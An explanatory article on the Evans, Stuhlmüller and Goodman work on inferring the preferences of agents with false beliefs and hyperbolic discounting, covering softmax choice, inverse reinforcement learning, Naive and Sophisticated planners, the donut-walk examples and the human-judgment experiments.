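# Inferring the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent and Time-Inconsistent Agents

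## Why choices are an imperfect guide to preferences

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists use it to predict how buyers will respond to a tax, cognitive scientists to explain how people understand one another, and software companies to decide what to recommend. Most methods assume that people choose what is best by their own standards, apart from random errors. In 2015, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford University began publishing methods that drop this assumption.

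Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues repeatedly use the example of a man who smokes every day and wants to quit. Their online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, calls him Fred. He has tried to quit several times, he knows what smoking does to his health, and he has learned from experience how strong the cravings are. A program that records what Fred does each day will soon predict, almost without error, that he will smoke tomorrow. If the same program treats his choices as a measure of his values, it will rank smoking above quitting, and a service that acts on the ranking will offer him cigarettes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that a model can predict such a person well and still fail to identify what he values.

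### From utilities to choices

A utility function assigns each outcome or action a number that represents how much the agent values it. In the textbook's example, Tom is choosing a restaurant, and his meal will be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). At the Italian restaurant, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. At the French restaurant, they are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability. It is 3.2 for the Italian meal and 5.3 for the French one, so a perfectly rational Tom would always choose the French restaurant.

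People are less reliable than that, so modelers usually add noise through the softmax rule, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action *a* proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a))

The parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 1, Tom chooses French with probability e^5.3 / (e^5.3 + e^3.2), or about 89 percent. At α = 0 he picks at random, at α = 2 he chooses French more than 98 percent of the time, and as α grows without limit, his probability of making a mistake approaches zero. For a given α, this probability depends only on the difference between the two expected utilities (here 2.1), so mistakes are less common when they lose more utility.

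Economists reached the same formula by different reasoning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In the economists' model, the chooser makes no mistakes. Tom always takes the best option, but his choices look random to an observer who cannot see everything he knows about his mood and his evening. The first Bayesian version of the method in machine learning treats the randomness as error. The two interpretations have much the same implications for Fred's case, because the randomness doesn't favor any particular option in either.

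Most decisions come in sequences, and an early choice changes which later ones are open. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a utility for taking each action in each state. (Many versions also include a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.) For someone walking through a town to find dinner, the state is the current street corner, the actions are the directions to walk in, and the transition rule moves the walker to the next corner. The value of a step is its immediate utility plus the expected value of what comes after:

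EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. Planning therefore always includes a forecast of the agent's own later behavior. In the standard model this forecast is correct, but much of Evans's work concerns agents who predict their own behavior wrongly.

In the standard model, the agent also sees the true state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden. The agent assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability by how likely the new observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose Tom is 80 percent sure that a restaurant is open. Then he notices dark windows, which he would expect 10 percent of the time at an open restaurant and 90 percent of the time at a closed one. "Open"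 now has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "closed" has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so his confidence that it is open falls to 31 percent. If he turns around and the restaurant was in fact open, his choice is evidence of what he believed but only weak evidence of what he likes to eat.

### Running the model backward

The discussion so far goes from values to behavior. A slide by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, for *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, illustrates the reverse direction using the example of Alice. The first half of the slide shows her preferences, with question marks over her choices, while the second half shows her choices and puts the question marks over her preferences.

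Bayes' rule makes the reversal precise. Suppose an observer knows the two restaurants' records but doesn't know which of two kinds of diner Tom is. Tom may be the cautious diner described above, who chooses French 89 percent of the time, or a thrill-seeker who values a spectacular meal at 30 instead of 8. For the thrill-seeker, the expected utilities are 7.6 for Italian and 6.4 for French, so at α = 1 he chooses French only 23 percent of the time. If the observer starts with even odds, one French dinner raises the probability that Tom is cautious to 79 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent. A real application has many more candidate utility functions and a planner that must look many steps ahead, but the observer still reweights each candidate by how probable it makes the observed behavior.

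AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to obtain reward functions for artificial agents. The second purpose matters because nobody knows how to write down the reward function for tasks such as scrambling an egg properly. Cognitive scientists developed a similar method by studying how people understand each other. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an onlooker infers someone's goals by Bayesian inference over a model of rational planning. They called this inverse planning.

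One could instead copy the behavior without inferring utilities, which works as long as circumstances stay the same. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and barely changed the rate, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed how the same drivers would behave under other rates. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which uses 110 million trips and a route-preference model with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

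These successes depend on how accurate the assumed planner is. The data contain only actions, and the planner connects those actions to values, so any error in the planner passes into the inferred utilities. Even with the right planner, several utility functions can fit the same behavior equally well.

### Why random noise cannot explain the smoker

Suppose Fred smokes on 95 days out of 100. With two options a day and α fixed at 1, the softmax rule fits this record if the utility of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units. The fitted model correctly predicts a 95 percent chance that he smokes tomorrow, but it implies that he prefers smoking when he actually prefers to abstain.

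Adjusting the noise does not help, because softmax always makes the better option at least as probable as the worse one. Even with maximum noise, Fred would choose each option half the time. The model therefore cannot represent someone who values the better option but tends to choose the worse one. More data only strengthens the wrong conclusion. If Fred smokes ten days in a row, any hypothesis on which he would rather abstain gives that record a probability of at most 0.5^10, while the hypothesis that he prefers smoking by 2.9 units gives it 0.95^10, a ratio of at least about 600 to 1. An observer who started with an open mind would become nearly certain that Fred prefers smoking, when in fact he would rather abstain.

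Increasing the noise also misrepresents Fred's other choices. A low α applies to all his decisions, so it implies that he chooses his restaurants, his route to work and his investments almost at random, which he does not. According to the textbook, a large departure from the optimum in one domain does not imply erratic behavior in all the others, and people are predictable even when they err. For example, they plan to finish assignments early but finish them just before the deadline, and they keep smoking while they buy nicotine patches and throw away cigarettes.

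Another way to defend the assumption that Fred chooses optimally is to say that he places a high value on relief from craving on the day itself. Smoking is then the right decision, but buying patches now looks like a mistake, since it costs money and works against what he supposedly wants. False belief is a more promising explanation in general, because an optimal planner can start from any beliefs, and much odd behavior makes sense once we know what the person believed. But it fits Fred badly because he is well informed. One could say that he briefly believes smoking is worth it, but some observation would have to cause that belief. According to the textbook, a craving changes what Fred wants but gives him no new information about the world.

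Softmax is still useful in general. It is simple, has held up in tests of human choice, and suits tasks such as throwing a ball, where misses scatter around the target. It also remains the default. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the standard methods as assuming an optimal policy plus decision noise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, still count the assumption of near-optimal humans as a major limitation of inverse reinforcement learning. They consider a viewer who tries one film genre after another before discovering a taste for thrillers. The early choices are poor evidence of taste because the viewer is still learning what they like, not because they are giving in to temptation.

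### Biases and limits

The textbook sorts the sources of systematic error into two groups, cognitive bounds and cognitive biases. Cognitive bounds are limits of memory and computation. For example, a visitor who walks around a large city forgets where most of the restaurants were and takes an inefficient route back a few days later. No one can quickly memorize a long random string, however high the stakes. Machines have such limits too, since exact planning under uncertainty takes time that grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. The textbook uses "cognitive biases" to mean errors peculiar to humans on problems that a simple program could easily solve. Its examples are framing effects, where the wording of a choice changes the answer, and time inconsistency, where people make plans and later abandon them although they have learned nothing new.

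The authors do not claim that this line is scientifically well founded. Many psychologists think biases come from mental shortcuts that are a sensible response to limited time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, some describing how people decide and others prescribing how they should.

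A cognitive limit can mislead an observer as badly as a bias can, so the classification matters less for inferring preferences than it may seem. The slides for Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's conference talk include a hiker, John, who must choose between a short peak and a taller, more spectacular one that carries a small risk of disaster. John judges each climb by imagining a handful of ways it might go. If the risk is 1 in 100 and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them ends badly, and he sets off for the tall peak. An observer who assumes that he plans exactly must conclude that the view is worth the danger to him, so its extra utility must exceed roughly the risk times the utility he would lose in a disaster. If the risk is ten times larger and John still overlooks it, the observer must ascribe about ten times as much utility to the view. Kumar (2016)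 writes in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a progress report on the project, that the 2015 workshop paper on such agents showed that methods assuming optimality can make arbitrarily bad mistakes.

As a remedy, Evans and his coauthors proposed including biases and limits in the model of how a person plans, and inferring them along with the person's preferences. A hypothesis about Fred then covers both what he values and how he plans. One such hypothesis is that he values quitting but gives in. The method can still infer that an agent is unbiased if the agent shows no sign of bias.

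### Where the project came from

*Learning Structured Preferences* (Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, 2010) examined how people infer others' preferences over combinations of goods. In the study, 480 online participants saw someone choose between bundles, such as four days on the beach and two on a cruise, or three on the beach and four on a cruise. They were then asked which bundle the person should take next. Their answers depended on how the goods work together. Participants treated goods that are useful only in a fixed proportion differently from the rest, but did not distinguish between the other two kinds of combination the study considered.

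That study used softmax choice and assumed rational agents, but it used rationality as a theory of how an onlooker reasons about other people. The models it built on could therefore be right even if people are not rational, as long as people expect one another to be. To find out what Fred really values, the assumption has to be true of Fred himself.

Evans took this up in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), which he wrote under the philosopher Roger White in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy. The first chapter separates a person's actual preferences from the ones they would have if better informed. The second develops the central modeling idea, which is to represent agents with false beliefs and time inconsistency as probabilistic programs. These programs can be run forward to simulate behavior or conditioned on data to infer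 their hidden inputs. The third chapter returns to combinations of goods.

The work became a research program at Oxford and Stanford. Evans moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, and the 2016 paper lists him there and his coauthors, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, at Stanford. Stuhlmüller and Goodman had designed WebPPL, the programming language the team used to write its agents. Daniel Hawthorne, a Stanford psychologist, helped with the surveys that compared the model's inferences with people's. The preprint appeared in December 2015, and Evans presented the work the following February at AAAI, a major AI conference. He also led the writing of the textbook, to which Daniel Filan, then a research assistant, and John Salvatier, a software engineer, contributed substantially.

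The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, provided the main funding. Its grant record, *Inferring Human Values*, lists Evans as principal investigator and a recommended amount of $227,212. The US Office of Naval Research also supported Goodman, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported both Stanford authors.

The grant's full title adds *Learning "Ought", not "Is"*. The team planned to develop algorithms that learn preferences from people who plan badly and act on impulse, test them on real-world data, and compare the results with people's own judgments of what they prefer. It also planned to ask whether the approach could enable an AI to learn all human values. By September 2016, the two papers in Kumar's report had tested the method on small invented scenarios, and the researchers' ongoing projects had turned instead to human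 judgments and feedback given directly to a learning system.

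## The model: false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in one planner

Explaining Fred's behavior requires a planner that can value one thing, reliably do another, and still choose sensibly in the rest of life. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built one in 2016 by changing the standard planner in only two ways. Their agent may hold false beliefs, and it discounts later rewards hyperbolically, which can lead it to abandon its own plans. Other researchers had already inferred the preferences of agents with false beliefs, so the 2016 paper focuses on how false beliefs interact with other departures from optimal planning.

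### How a preference reverses

A discount function gives the weight of a reward d days away, relative to the same reward today. Exponential discounting uses the weight δ^d, where δ is a number slightly below 1, so each extra day reduces the weight by the same proportion. In an example from the textbook, δ is 0.95 and a person chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Today the offers are worth about $21 and $22. On day 30, they are worth $100 and $104.50. The ratio between them is the same, so the person still waits for the $110.

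Exponential discounting also keeps the total value of an endless future finite, which makes it convenient to compute with. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) observe in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that researchers still model people as exponential discounters because of the mathematical properties, despite behavioral evidence that people discount hyperbolically.

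Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay in days and k sets how strongly the person discounts. An extra day matters a lot when the reward is close and little when it is far off. At k = 2, a reward loses two-thirds of its value if it comes tomorrow instead of today, but only 18 percent if it comes in five days instead of four. This fits a common pattern in experiments. Asked a month ahead, most people prefer $110 to getting $100 a day earlier, but a significant proportion of them switch to the $100 once they can have it immediately.

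The formula also shows when a switch will occur. Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that the $100 is t days away and the $110 is one day later. When the $100 becomes available, the person takes it if 100 > 110/(1 + k), which means k > 0.1. Looking ahead from today, the person prefers the $110 if

110 / (1 + k(t + 1)) > 100 / (1 + kt)

which simplifies to t > 10 − 1/k. A reversal requires both conditions. With k = 1 and t = 30, the $110 is worth 3.44 today and the $100 is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait. On day 30 the comparison is 55 against 100, and the person takes the $100.

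With k = 2 and t = 4, the $100 is worth 11.1 today and the $110 is worth 10, so the person wants the smaller payment from the start and there is no reversal. The textbook sets this case as an exercise and then mistakenly discusses it as an example of changing one's mind. At four days' distance, only a k between 0.1 and about 0.17 produces a reversal. The example in Evans's conference slides, $70 in seven days against $80 in eight, is safer because it reverses for every k above 1/7.

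Hyperbolic discounting is not the only kind that can produce reversals. The textbook cites a 1955 proof by the economist Robert Strotz that exponential discounting is the only kind under which the best plan never changes with time, and the slides state without qualification that any other kind implies time inconsistency. That is true only if the person always measures delay from the current moment. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of the economics, points out that a person who never changes the weight given to each date is consistent, whatever those weights are. In the example, the preference reverses because the person measures delay afresh from day 30. If they kept using the weights from day 0, the $110 would still be ahead on day 30, by 3.44 to 3.23.

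### Putting delay into the planner

A discount function is enough to settle a single choice between two payments, but it does not supply the forecast of later choices that a longer plan needs. The 2016 model handles discounting and forecasting together by adding a delay, d, to the expected-utility recursion:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The delay counts how many steps ahead of the present an imagined action lies. It is 0 for the action the agent is about to take, 1 for the next action, and so on. Each imagined step adds its own discounted utility to the total. Choice follows the softmax rule as before, now with the delay included:

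P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

Whenever the agent takes a real action, d is 0. After each step, it plans again with d reset to 0.

Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict a′, their own next action. A Naive agent simulates its future self at delay d + 1. It assumes that when it gets to the next corner, it will still weigh rewards as it does now, on the flat part of the curve. A Sophisticated agent simulates its future self at delay 0. It knows that the next corner will then be the present, and that it will give much more weight to rewards close to that corner. Both types still value the predicted action at delay d + 1, because its rewards are that far away from the self who is planning, so the Sophisticated agent predicts its later choice using its later weights but judges the result by its present ones.

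In the money example with k = 1, a Naive agent looking 30 days ahead expects to get the $110, which is worth $3.44 to it today. A Sophisticated agent expects to give in and take the $100, worth $3.23 today, so it would pay up to 21 cents now for a contract that forces it to wait. The Naive agent wouldn't pay for the contract because it already expects to wait, but on day 30 it takes the $100.

If k is 0, the two types behave identically. They would also make the same plans under exponential discounting, apart from softmax noise, because moving the simulated self from delay d + 1 to delay 0 multiplies all its values by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

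Real people probably fall between the two types. Economists often model someone who knows about the bias but underestimates it, but the 2016 model has no such agent. The evidence on contracts like the 21-cent one is mixed. Ericson and Laibson report that people seldom buy pure commitments in ordinary markets, and that participants in experiments often accept them but typically will not pay for them. Among the exceptions, about a third of a group of Indian rickshaw drivers in one field study gave up roughly 10 percent of their daily income for a week so that certain payments would depend on staying sober. Naive agents would have low demand for commitments, but low demand could also mean that commitments are expensive to provide or too rigid for an uncertain life.

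### Two walks to dinner

The paper's main example is a walk through a small grid of streets. Donut South, a branch of a donut chain, is 4 steps from the start. The shortest route to a vegetarian café takes 7 steps and runs right past a second branch, Donut North, which is 5 steps from the start. A 9-step route around the other side of the block avoids Donut North.

Each restaurant gives the diner one utility on arrival, for how the food tastes, and another a step later, for how it feels to have eaten it. Suppose donuts give 10 and then −10, while the vegetarian meal gives −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donuts total 0 and the vegetarian meal totals 10. Let k be 1, and ignore softmax noise and the effort of walking.

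From the start, the café is worth −10/8 + 20/9, or 0.97, by the short route. Donut North is worth 10/6 − 10/7, or 0.24. At that distance the pleasure of the donuts and the regret afterward have almost the same weight and nearly cancel out. The values change as the walker moves along the short route:

| Steps walked | Value of Donut North | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
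| 2 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

Alice is the paper's Naive walker. At the start, she predicts what she will do beside Donut North using her present weights, 0.24 against 0.97, so she expects to walk past. She values the café more for the first three steps. On the corner beside the shop, she values the donuts more, by 1.67 to 1.50, and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to Donut South, which was closer.

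Beth, the Sophisticated walker, has the same utilities and k. When she imagines the corner beside Donut North, she uses the weights she will have there and correctly predicts that she will go in. She therefore values the short route at 0.24, for the donuts, rather than 0.97, for the café. Donut South is worth 0.33, and the detour to the café is worth −10/10 + 20/11, or 0.82. She takes the detour, walking two extra steps to avoid being tempted by Donut North.

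Beth's caution depends on her options. If the detour were closed, she would go straight to Donut South, since she would end up eating donuts anyway and would rather have them sooner. If the later benefit of the vegetarian meal were 21 instead of 20, the café would be worth 1.70 on the critical corner. Beth would foresee that she could resist the donuts, and both women would take the short route past them.

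The prediction also depends on the shape of the discount curve. Economists more often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives the present a weight of 1 and a reward d periods away a weight of βδ^d, with β below 1. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, Alice still walks past Donut North. When she is on the corner beside it, all the utilities are at least one step away, so she halves them, and the donuts total 0 and the café 5. Under this rule she would be tempted only if the pleasure counted as part of the present, so the prediction depends on how much time one step represents. Ericson and Laibson list the question of how soon "now" is among the field's open problems.

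### Adding false beliefs

So far both walkers know which restaurants are open. To model ignorance, the paper gives the agent a belief about the true state, which it updates as Tom did when he saw the dark windows. The agent averages its expected utility over the states it considers possible. With b for the current belief, the recursion becomes

EU(b, a, d) = E[U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + EU(b′, a′, d + 1)]

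where the average covers the possible states s, what the agent might see next, and what it would then do. The new belief b′ takes that next observation into account. The agent can therefore plan to walk somewhere, look, and decide afterward. The Naive and Sophisticated types differ just as before, in the delay at which they simulate a′.

The agent may start with false beliefs, but it updates them perfectly on new evidence. The model therefore covers misinformed people, but not people who ignore evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

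A false belief can produce exactly the path that Beth takes to avoid the donuts. Suppose a third restaurant, a noodle shop, stands 5 steps from the start, just off the detour. Noodles give a utility of 12 on arrival and nothing afterward. The shop is closed, but a Naive walker is 80 percent sure that it is open and can check only from the corner next to it. The walker values the trip at 0.8 × 12/6, plus 0.2 × 0.82 for going on to the café if the shop is closed. The total is 1.76, well above the 0.97 for the short route to the café, so the walker sets out for noodles, sees that the shop is closed and continues to the café.

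### The planner as a program

The equations refer to each other in a circle. To choose an action, the agent needs its expected utility, and to compute that, it needs to know which action it will choose next. Programmers call this mutual recursion, and it translates directly into two functions that call each other. In outline, the Naive planner without uncertainty looks like this:

```
choose(state, d):
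    for each possible action:
        weight = exp(alpha * value(state, action, d))
    pick an action at random, in proportion to its weight

value(state, action, d):
    gain = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * d)
    if the walk ends here: return gain
    new_state = result of the action
    later = choose(new_state, d + 1)
    return gain + average of value(new_state, later, d + 1)
```

The recursion ends because every chain of imagined steps reaches a restaurant or runs out of time. The Naive planner becomes Sophisticated if the call to `choose` inside `value` passes 0 instead of d + 1. The other delay stays the same.

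The original, written in WebPPL, is about as short. A WebPPL program can draw an action at random and then add a score to that draw. WebPPL treats scores as logarithms of relative probability, so adding α times the expected utility as the score gives exactly the softmax rule. A separate simulator moves the agent through the real world by calling `choose` with d = 0 at each step. The agent's imagined future and its real one therefore come from different pieces of code and can differ, as they do for Alice.

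If run as written, the program repeats a lot of work. With three possible moves per step, looking ahead ten steps produces 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of moves. But a walker who can only go left, go right or stay put on a line can be in at most 21 places after ten steps, so most of the sequences lead to problems the program has already solved. The textbook's programs store each answer and reuse it, so the running time grows polynomially with the number of states and steps instead of exponentially.

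### Inferring the whole agent

An agent in this model is completely described by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The model describes an agent by its initial belief about the world, utility function, type, discount constant and noise parameter. The type Y specifies whether the agent discounts and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Alice and Beth differ only in Y, while the disappointed noodle-seeker differs from Alice in initial belief and in the value placed on noodles.

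An observer who sees a series of actions applies Bayes' rule to all five components at once:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

To find the probability of the actions under a given θ, the observer runs the planner with θ at each point along the path and multiplies together the probabilities it gives to the actions the agent took. The observer always runs the planner from d = 0, because larger delays occur only when the agent imagines its future choices. In the textbook's version, the observer also knows what the agent saw along the way, so it can track how the agent's belief changes.

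The money example shows how choices constrain k. Suppose noise is negligible and utility is proportional to money. Someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow must have a k above 0.1. If the same person would choose $110 in five days over $100 in four, k must be below about 0.17. A preference for $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 adds no information, because every positive k implies it. Choices at several delays can therefore determine k closely when many choices at a single delay would not.

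For P(θ), the authors gave every component an independent, uniform prior within fixed limits. They replaced each continuous quantity with a grid of values and computed the posterior exactly by enumerating every combination. This avoids sampling error, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Three kinds of restaurant with two utilities each need six numbers, and ten values for each number make a million utility functions, even before the observer considers beliefs, types, discount constants or noise levels. Each candidate agent also has to plan its own walk, so the approach suits a small grid of streets much better than a city.

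The result is a joint distribution, so it captures how the components depend on each other. For example, a high utility for noodles may be plausible only if the agent believes the shop is open. An observer who first fixed the belief and then estimated the utilities would lose this dependence.

### Which self's preferences count?

The 2016 paper takes an agent's preferences to be U, the utilities before discounting, and treats k as part of a bias. On this reading, Alice prefers the café, 10 to 0, and made a mistake at the corner. The equations also allow us to treat the discounting as part of what Alice wants, in which case she wanted donuts at the corner and made no mistake in getting them.

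Researchers often make the same choice, scoring a planner by real costs and not by the planner's own evaluation. Kleinberg and Oren (2018) do this in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, where a naive planner has to reach a goal through a network of steps and counts every cost after the next step at half its value. A route with costs of 16, 2 and 2 appears to cost 18, so the planner prefers one with costs of 8, 8 and 8, which appears to cost 16. After the first step, the planner switches to a branch costing 2 and then 16, because it appears to cost 10 and the original route's remaining steps appear to cost 12. The trip costs 26, compared with 20 for the best route. Using real costs seems natural for time or money, but it is less obvious for the pleasure of a donut.

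Economists disagree about how to judge the welfare of someone whose preferences change over time. Ericson and Laibson describe a person who plans to put money into a retirement account next month and then spends it when the month arrives. The person chose both, so the usual practice of inferring welfare from choices gives no obvious answer. A common solution is to use the person's long-run preferences, without the extra weight on the present, on the grounds that these are the preferences that persist. An alternative treats each self as a separate person and calls an outcome better only if it makes none of them worse off. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel go further in declining to favor one self over another. They argue that judgments of welfare must rest on choice, and they propose a standard that never overrules a person's choice.

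Their objection applies to Alice. If she would book the café in the morning but pick donuts at the door, a standard consistent with both choices cannot rank the two meals. A program that ranks them anyway has adopted the morning self's preference without any basis in her behavior. Ericson and Laibson use the general term "present-focused preferences" because calling the behavior a "bias" presumes that it is a mistake. The textbook acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. If Beth can bind her later selves, she does better by her present standards than a Naive agent would, but her later selves would do better by their own standards if she were Naive.

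The main reply comes from John Beshears and colleagues, who distinguish revealed preferences, which explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two can differ, and the researchers suggest several ways to identify the normative ones. Their reply is strongest when the person's own conduct supports it. Fred pays for nicotine patches and Beth walks two extra steps, so both give something up to restrain a later self. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they give every self's wishes equal standing. A defender of Bernheim and Rangel can answer that these choices, too, were each made by one self at one time. The reply is also weaker for Alice, who did not try to restrain herself.

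The 2016 paper's standard is also more demanding than siding with the earlier self. At the start of her walk Alice values the café at 0.97 and Donut North at 0.24, and she never sees the choice as 10 against 0 anywhere on the street. She would approach those proportions if she considered the two meals from very far away, where a one-step difference in delay hardly changes the weights. The paper's agents either discount hyperbolically or do not discount at all, so the model cannot represent someone who is consistently and contentedly impatient. Yet the textbook acknowledges that exponential discounting might accurately describe some rational people's time preferences, and that models of human preferences should be able to represent them. Such a model could treat steady impatience as part of what a person values and only the reversals as bias.

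The dispute does not affect the inference, because the posterior covers k and Y as well as U, whichever of them one calls preferences. An observer who rejects the long-run view can use the same posterior to work out what Alice wants at each corner. Someone makes a value judgment when they use the result to decide whether to recommend the café or the donuts.

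## Experiments: do people read the same behavior the same way?

Alice is fictional, so the model's conclusions about her can't be checked against her real tastes. Evans and his coauthors instead showed the same walks to people. They assumed that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations, such as looking for somewhere to eat, so agreement with human judges would count in the model's favor. In his slides, Evans adds that the examples should show how ignoring bias leads to mistakes in everyday, uncontrived scenarios.

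### A walker who knows the facts

In the simplest case, the observer knows that Alice is fully informed and that the two donut branches are identical. When Alice walks toward the café but goes into Donut North, the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the vegetarian meal more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them on the way.

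This range is narrow in the previous section's example, where the later benefit of the vegetarian meal was 20. If only that benefit changed, with k at 1 and no noise, Alice would go straight to Donut South when it was below about 14.3 and walk past Donut North to the café when it was above about 20.8. She would take her actual walk only between these values, where the vegetarian meal is worth about 4 to 11 units more in total than the donuts.

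In the matching experiment, 120 people judged either Alice's walk or Beth's detour after seeing two episodes in which the walker took an efficient route to the café. They scored four explanations for plausibility from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanation that the donuts tempted her scored highest on average, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for donuts, and the café being too far away. For Beth, avoiding temptation scored highest, ahead of variety, enjoying the walk, and wanting to try the noodle shop.

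People evidently accept temptation as an explanation when someone offers it. Some also think of it unprompted, since the four explanations came from those that people in a pilot study most often wrote in their own words. But the two earlier episodes had already suggested which food the walker preferred, so the subjects only had to explain a departure from that preference. The model is supposed to infer the preference and the bias together.

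### A walker who may be mistaken

In the next case, the walker is no longer assumed to be well informed. The noodle shop in Beth's episode is now closed, and she may not know it, so her detour could be a failed trip for noodles, like the one in the previous section. In the model's posterior, her taste for noodles matters only if she expected the shop to be open, in which case a strong taste fits the walk best.

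The posterior similarly links the café's utility to the discount constant. The detour is most plausible when the two are in balance, since Beth would have gone straight to the donuts if the utility were much lower and could have safely taken the short route if it were much higher.

For this case, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words. They saw no earlier episodes and weren't told that the walker knew which restaurants were open. In Alice's episode, one donut branch could also be better than the other. Evans and his coauthors sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other," and translated the categories into properties of the model's agents. For example, a false belief meant giving Donut South less than a 15 percent chance of being open, or the noodle shop more than an 85 percent chance. A preference meant liking Donut North better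 than Donut South. For each property, the researchers averaged the probability of the observed walk over all agents with that property, then rescaled the results to sum to 1.

The same three categories ranked highest for the model and for people, and few of the people's answers fell under "other." False belief and plain preference both scored higher than temptation. One subject wrote that the man wanted a donut and did not know there was a closer shop.

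Because the model averages over agents, a property scores highly if most of the agents who have it would take the walk. Someone who thinks Donut South is closed, or who likes Donut North better, will walk to Donut North under a wide range of utilities. A Naive agent will end up there through temptation only if its utilities fall in the narrow range described above. Suppose the observer initially considers every later benefit from 0 to 40 equally likely. Only about a sixth of those values produce Alice's walk, and the remaining Naive agents lower the average for temptation. Bayes' rule therefore favors explanations that do not need finely tuned utilities.

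People may have reached the same ranking simply because not knowing about a shop is a common reason for walking past it. The model's scores cannot test this because they leave out how common each property is. Under a uniform prior on beliefs from 0 to 1, only 15 percent of agents are that doubtful about Donut South, while about half like Donut North better. An onlooker choosing the most probable explanation should account for this difference. The properties also overlap, since a walker can be both Naive and misinformed. The authors sorted the answers themselves, into categories designed to match the model, and reported no check by an independent coder.

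The contrast with the first experiment is more informative than the match in ranking. When people knew that the walker was well informed and usually ate at the café, they favored temptation as the explanation. Without that information, temptation ranked below the other two explanations, as it should if people weigh the alternatives. But people also wrote explanations in this experiment instead of scoring them, so the information may not account for the whole shift.

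### Donuts twice, the café once

The last case is directly about what the walker prefers. The same walker appears in three episodes on different maps, eating donuts in two and taking Beth's detour to the café in the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, although counting choices would favor donuts two to one. Temptation can explain both donut meals, but a well-informed donut lover has little reason to take the detour. The probability is higher if the observer considers very noisy choices less likely from the start.

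A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise, which left its predictions of the walker's next choices highly uncertain. This is the paper's clearest example of a standard method and a bias-aware one leading to opposite conclusions from the same behavior.

Of the 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 percent thought that the walker preferred the café. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 percentage points either way, which includes an even split. That interval looks too narrow. If each subject answered once, 54 percent is 27 people, and the usual formula gives about 14 points either way, so 7 points is roughly one standard error. If all 50 had answered by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have picked the café about one time in three.

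The authors say that a majority agreed with the model, and that they found little support for the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the most valued one. The result counts against that idea as a description of people in general, because almost nobody would have picked the café if everyone had reasoned that way. But the idea fits the 46 percent who picked donuts, and people who were mostly guessing would also have split about evenly.

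The model's 0.59 is one observer's degree of confidence, while the 54 percent is the share of people who gave a particular answer, so their closeness is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If every subject had been 59 percent confident in the café and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named it. The two figures should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it, which the experiment did not test.

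### Stronger tests of the same idea

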